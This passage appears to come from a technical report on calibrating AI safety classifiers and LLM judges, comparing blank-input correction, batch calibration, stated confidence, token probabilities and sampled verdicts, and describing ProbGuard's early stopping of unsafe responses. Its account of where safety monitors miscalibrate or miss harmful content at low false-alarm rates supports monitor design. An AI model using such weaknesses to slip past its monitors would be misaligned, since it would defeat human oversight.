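The blank-input correction can go wrong when the model's answer to a blank input is right. WildGuard gives "safe" a probability of .995 for a blank request, which is indeed safe, but the correction treats this as bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by .995/.005 = 199. That raises an "unsafe" probability of .01 to .67. The correction lowered the ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on a set of harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

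A tendency towards "safe" can also reflect that most requests are harmless. Forcing the two labels to be equally likely on average would discard that information and give bad results on a dataset where nearly every request is harmful. Batch calibration, which pushes the labels towards equal averages, raised the average ECE on requests for all six classifiers that check them.

Normalising can discard information too. Some models refuse to continue when they read dangerous material, so an opening such as "I can't" may be evidence that a message is harmful. Dividing by the total probability of the listed verdicts removes this evidence, which is another reason to store that total.

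As with reordered options, an evaluator who keeps only the corrected verdict loses evidence of doubt. In the worked example, a "harmful" verdict with probability .57 is recorded the same way as one with probability .99.

### Stated confidence and sampled verdicts

Asking a judge to write out a probability avoids its preference for particular answer letters and works without access to token probabilities. On 490 pairs of responses, Landesberg found that stated probabilities had an average calibration error of .12, compared with .27 for token probabilities. When the token probability that the first response was better exceeded .80, it averaged .98, but that response won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities above .80 averaged .88, and the first response won 76% of the time.

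Other results favour token probabilities. *Reasoning's Razor*, a 2025 paper on detecting unsafe content and false statements, found that they worked better than stated confidence when false alarms had to stay below 1%. On several datasets, stated confidence caught nothing at that limit, probably because models state only a few different confidence values. If a model states 100% confidence in harm for 3% of harmless messages, no cut-off can catch any harmful ones while keeping false alarms below 1%. Stated confidence can therefore be better calibrated on average but worse for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

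A model's stated confidence and the probability of its chosen option also aren't interchangeable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Within a task, their average correlation was only .135, so a threshold set for one would not work for the other. Stated confidence was also worse calibrated in instruction-tuned models than in base models, with an average expected calibration error of .287 compared with .191.

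Sampling several full verdicts is better when a judge reasons first or often opens with something other than a verdict, because each sample shows what the judge concludes. However, each sample requires a full reply, and the method can't measure small differences near certainty. If the chance of "yes" is .98, ten samples will all be "yes" 82% of the time, and at .999 they will be 99% of the time. Sampling may also reveal little doubt in some models. When researchers drew five separate lines of reasoning from GuardReasoner-VL, two of them gave different verdicts on the same text only 2.5% of the time.

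*ProbGuard* (2026) samples many continuations of an unfinished response and uses the share that turn out unsafe as the risk. It then trains a small model to predict that share from the first ten next-token distributions, so that the model can stop a dangerous response early without sampling each time. Because the model predicts the share of unsafe continuations, different wordings of the same harmful reply count together.
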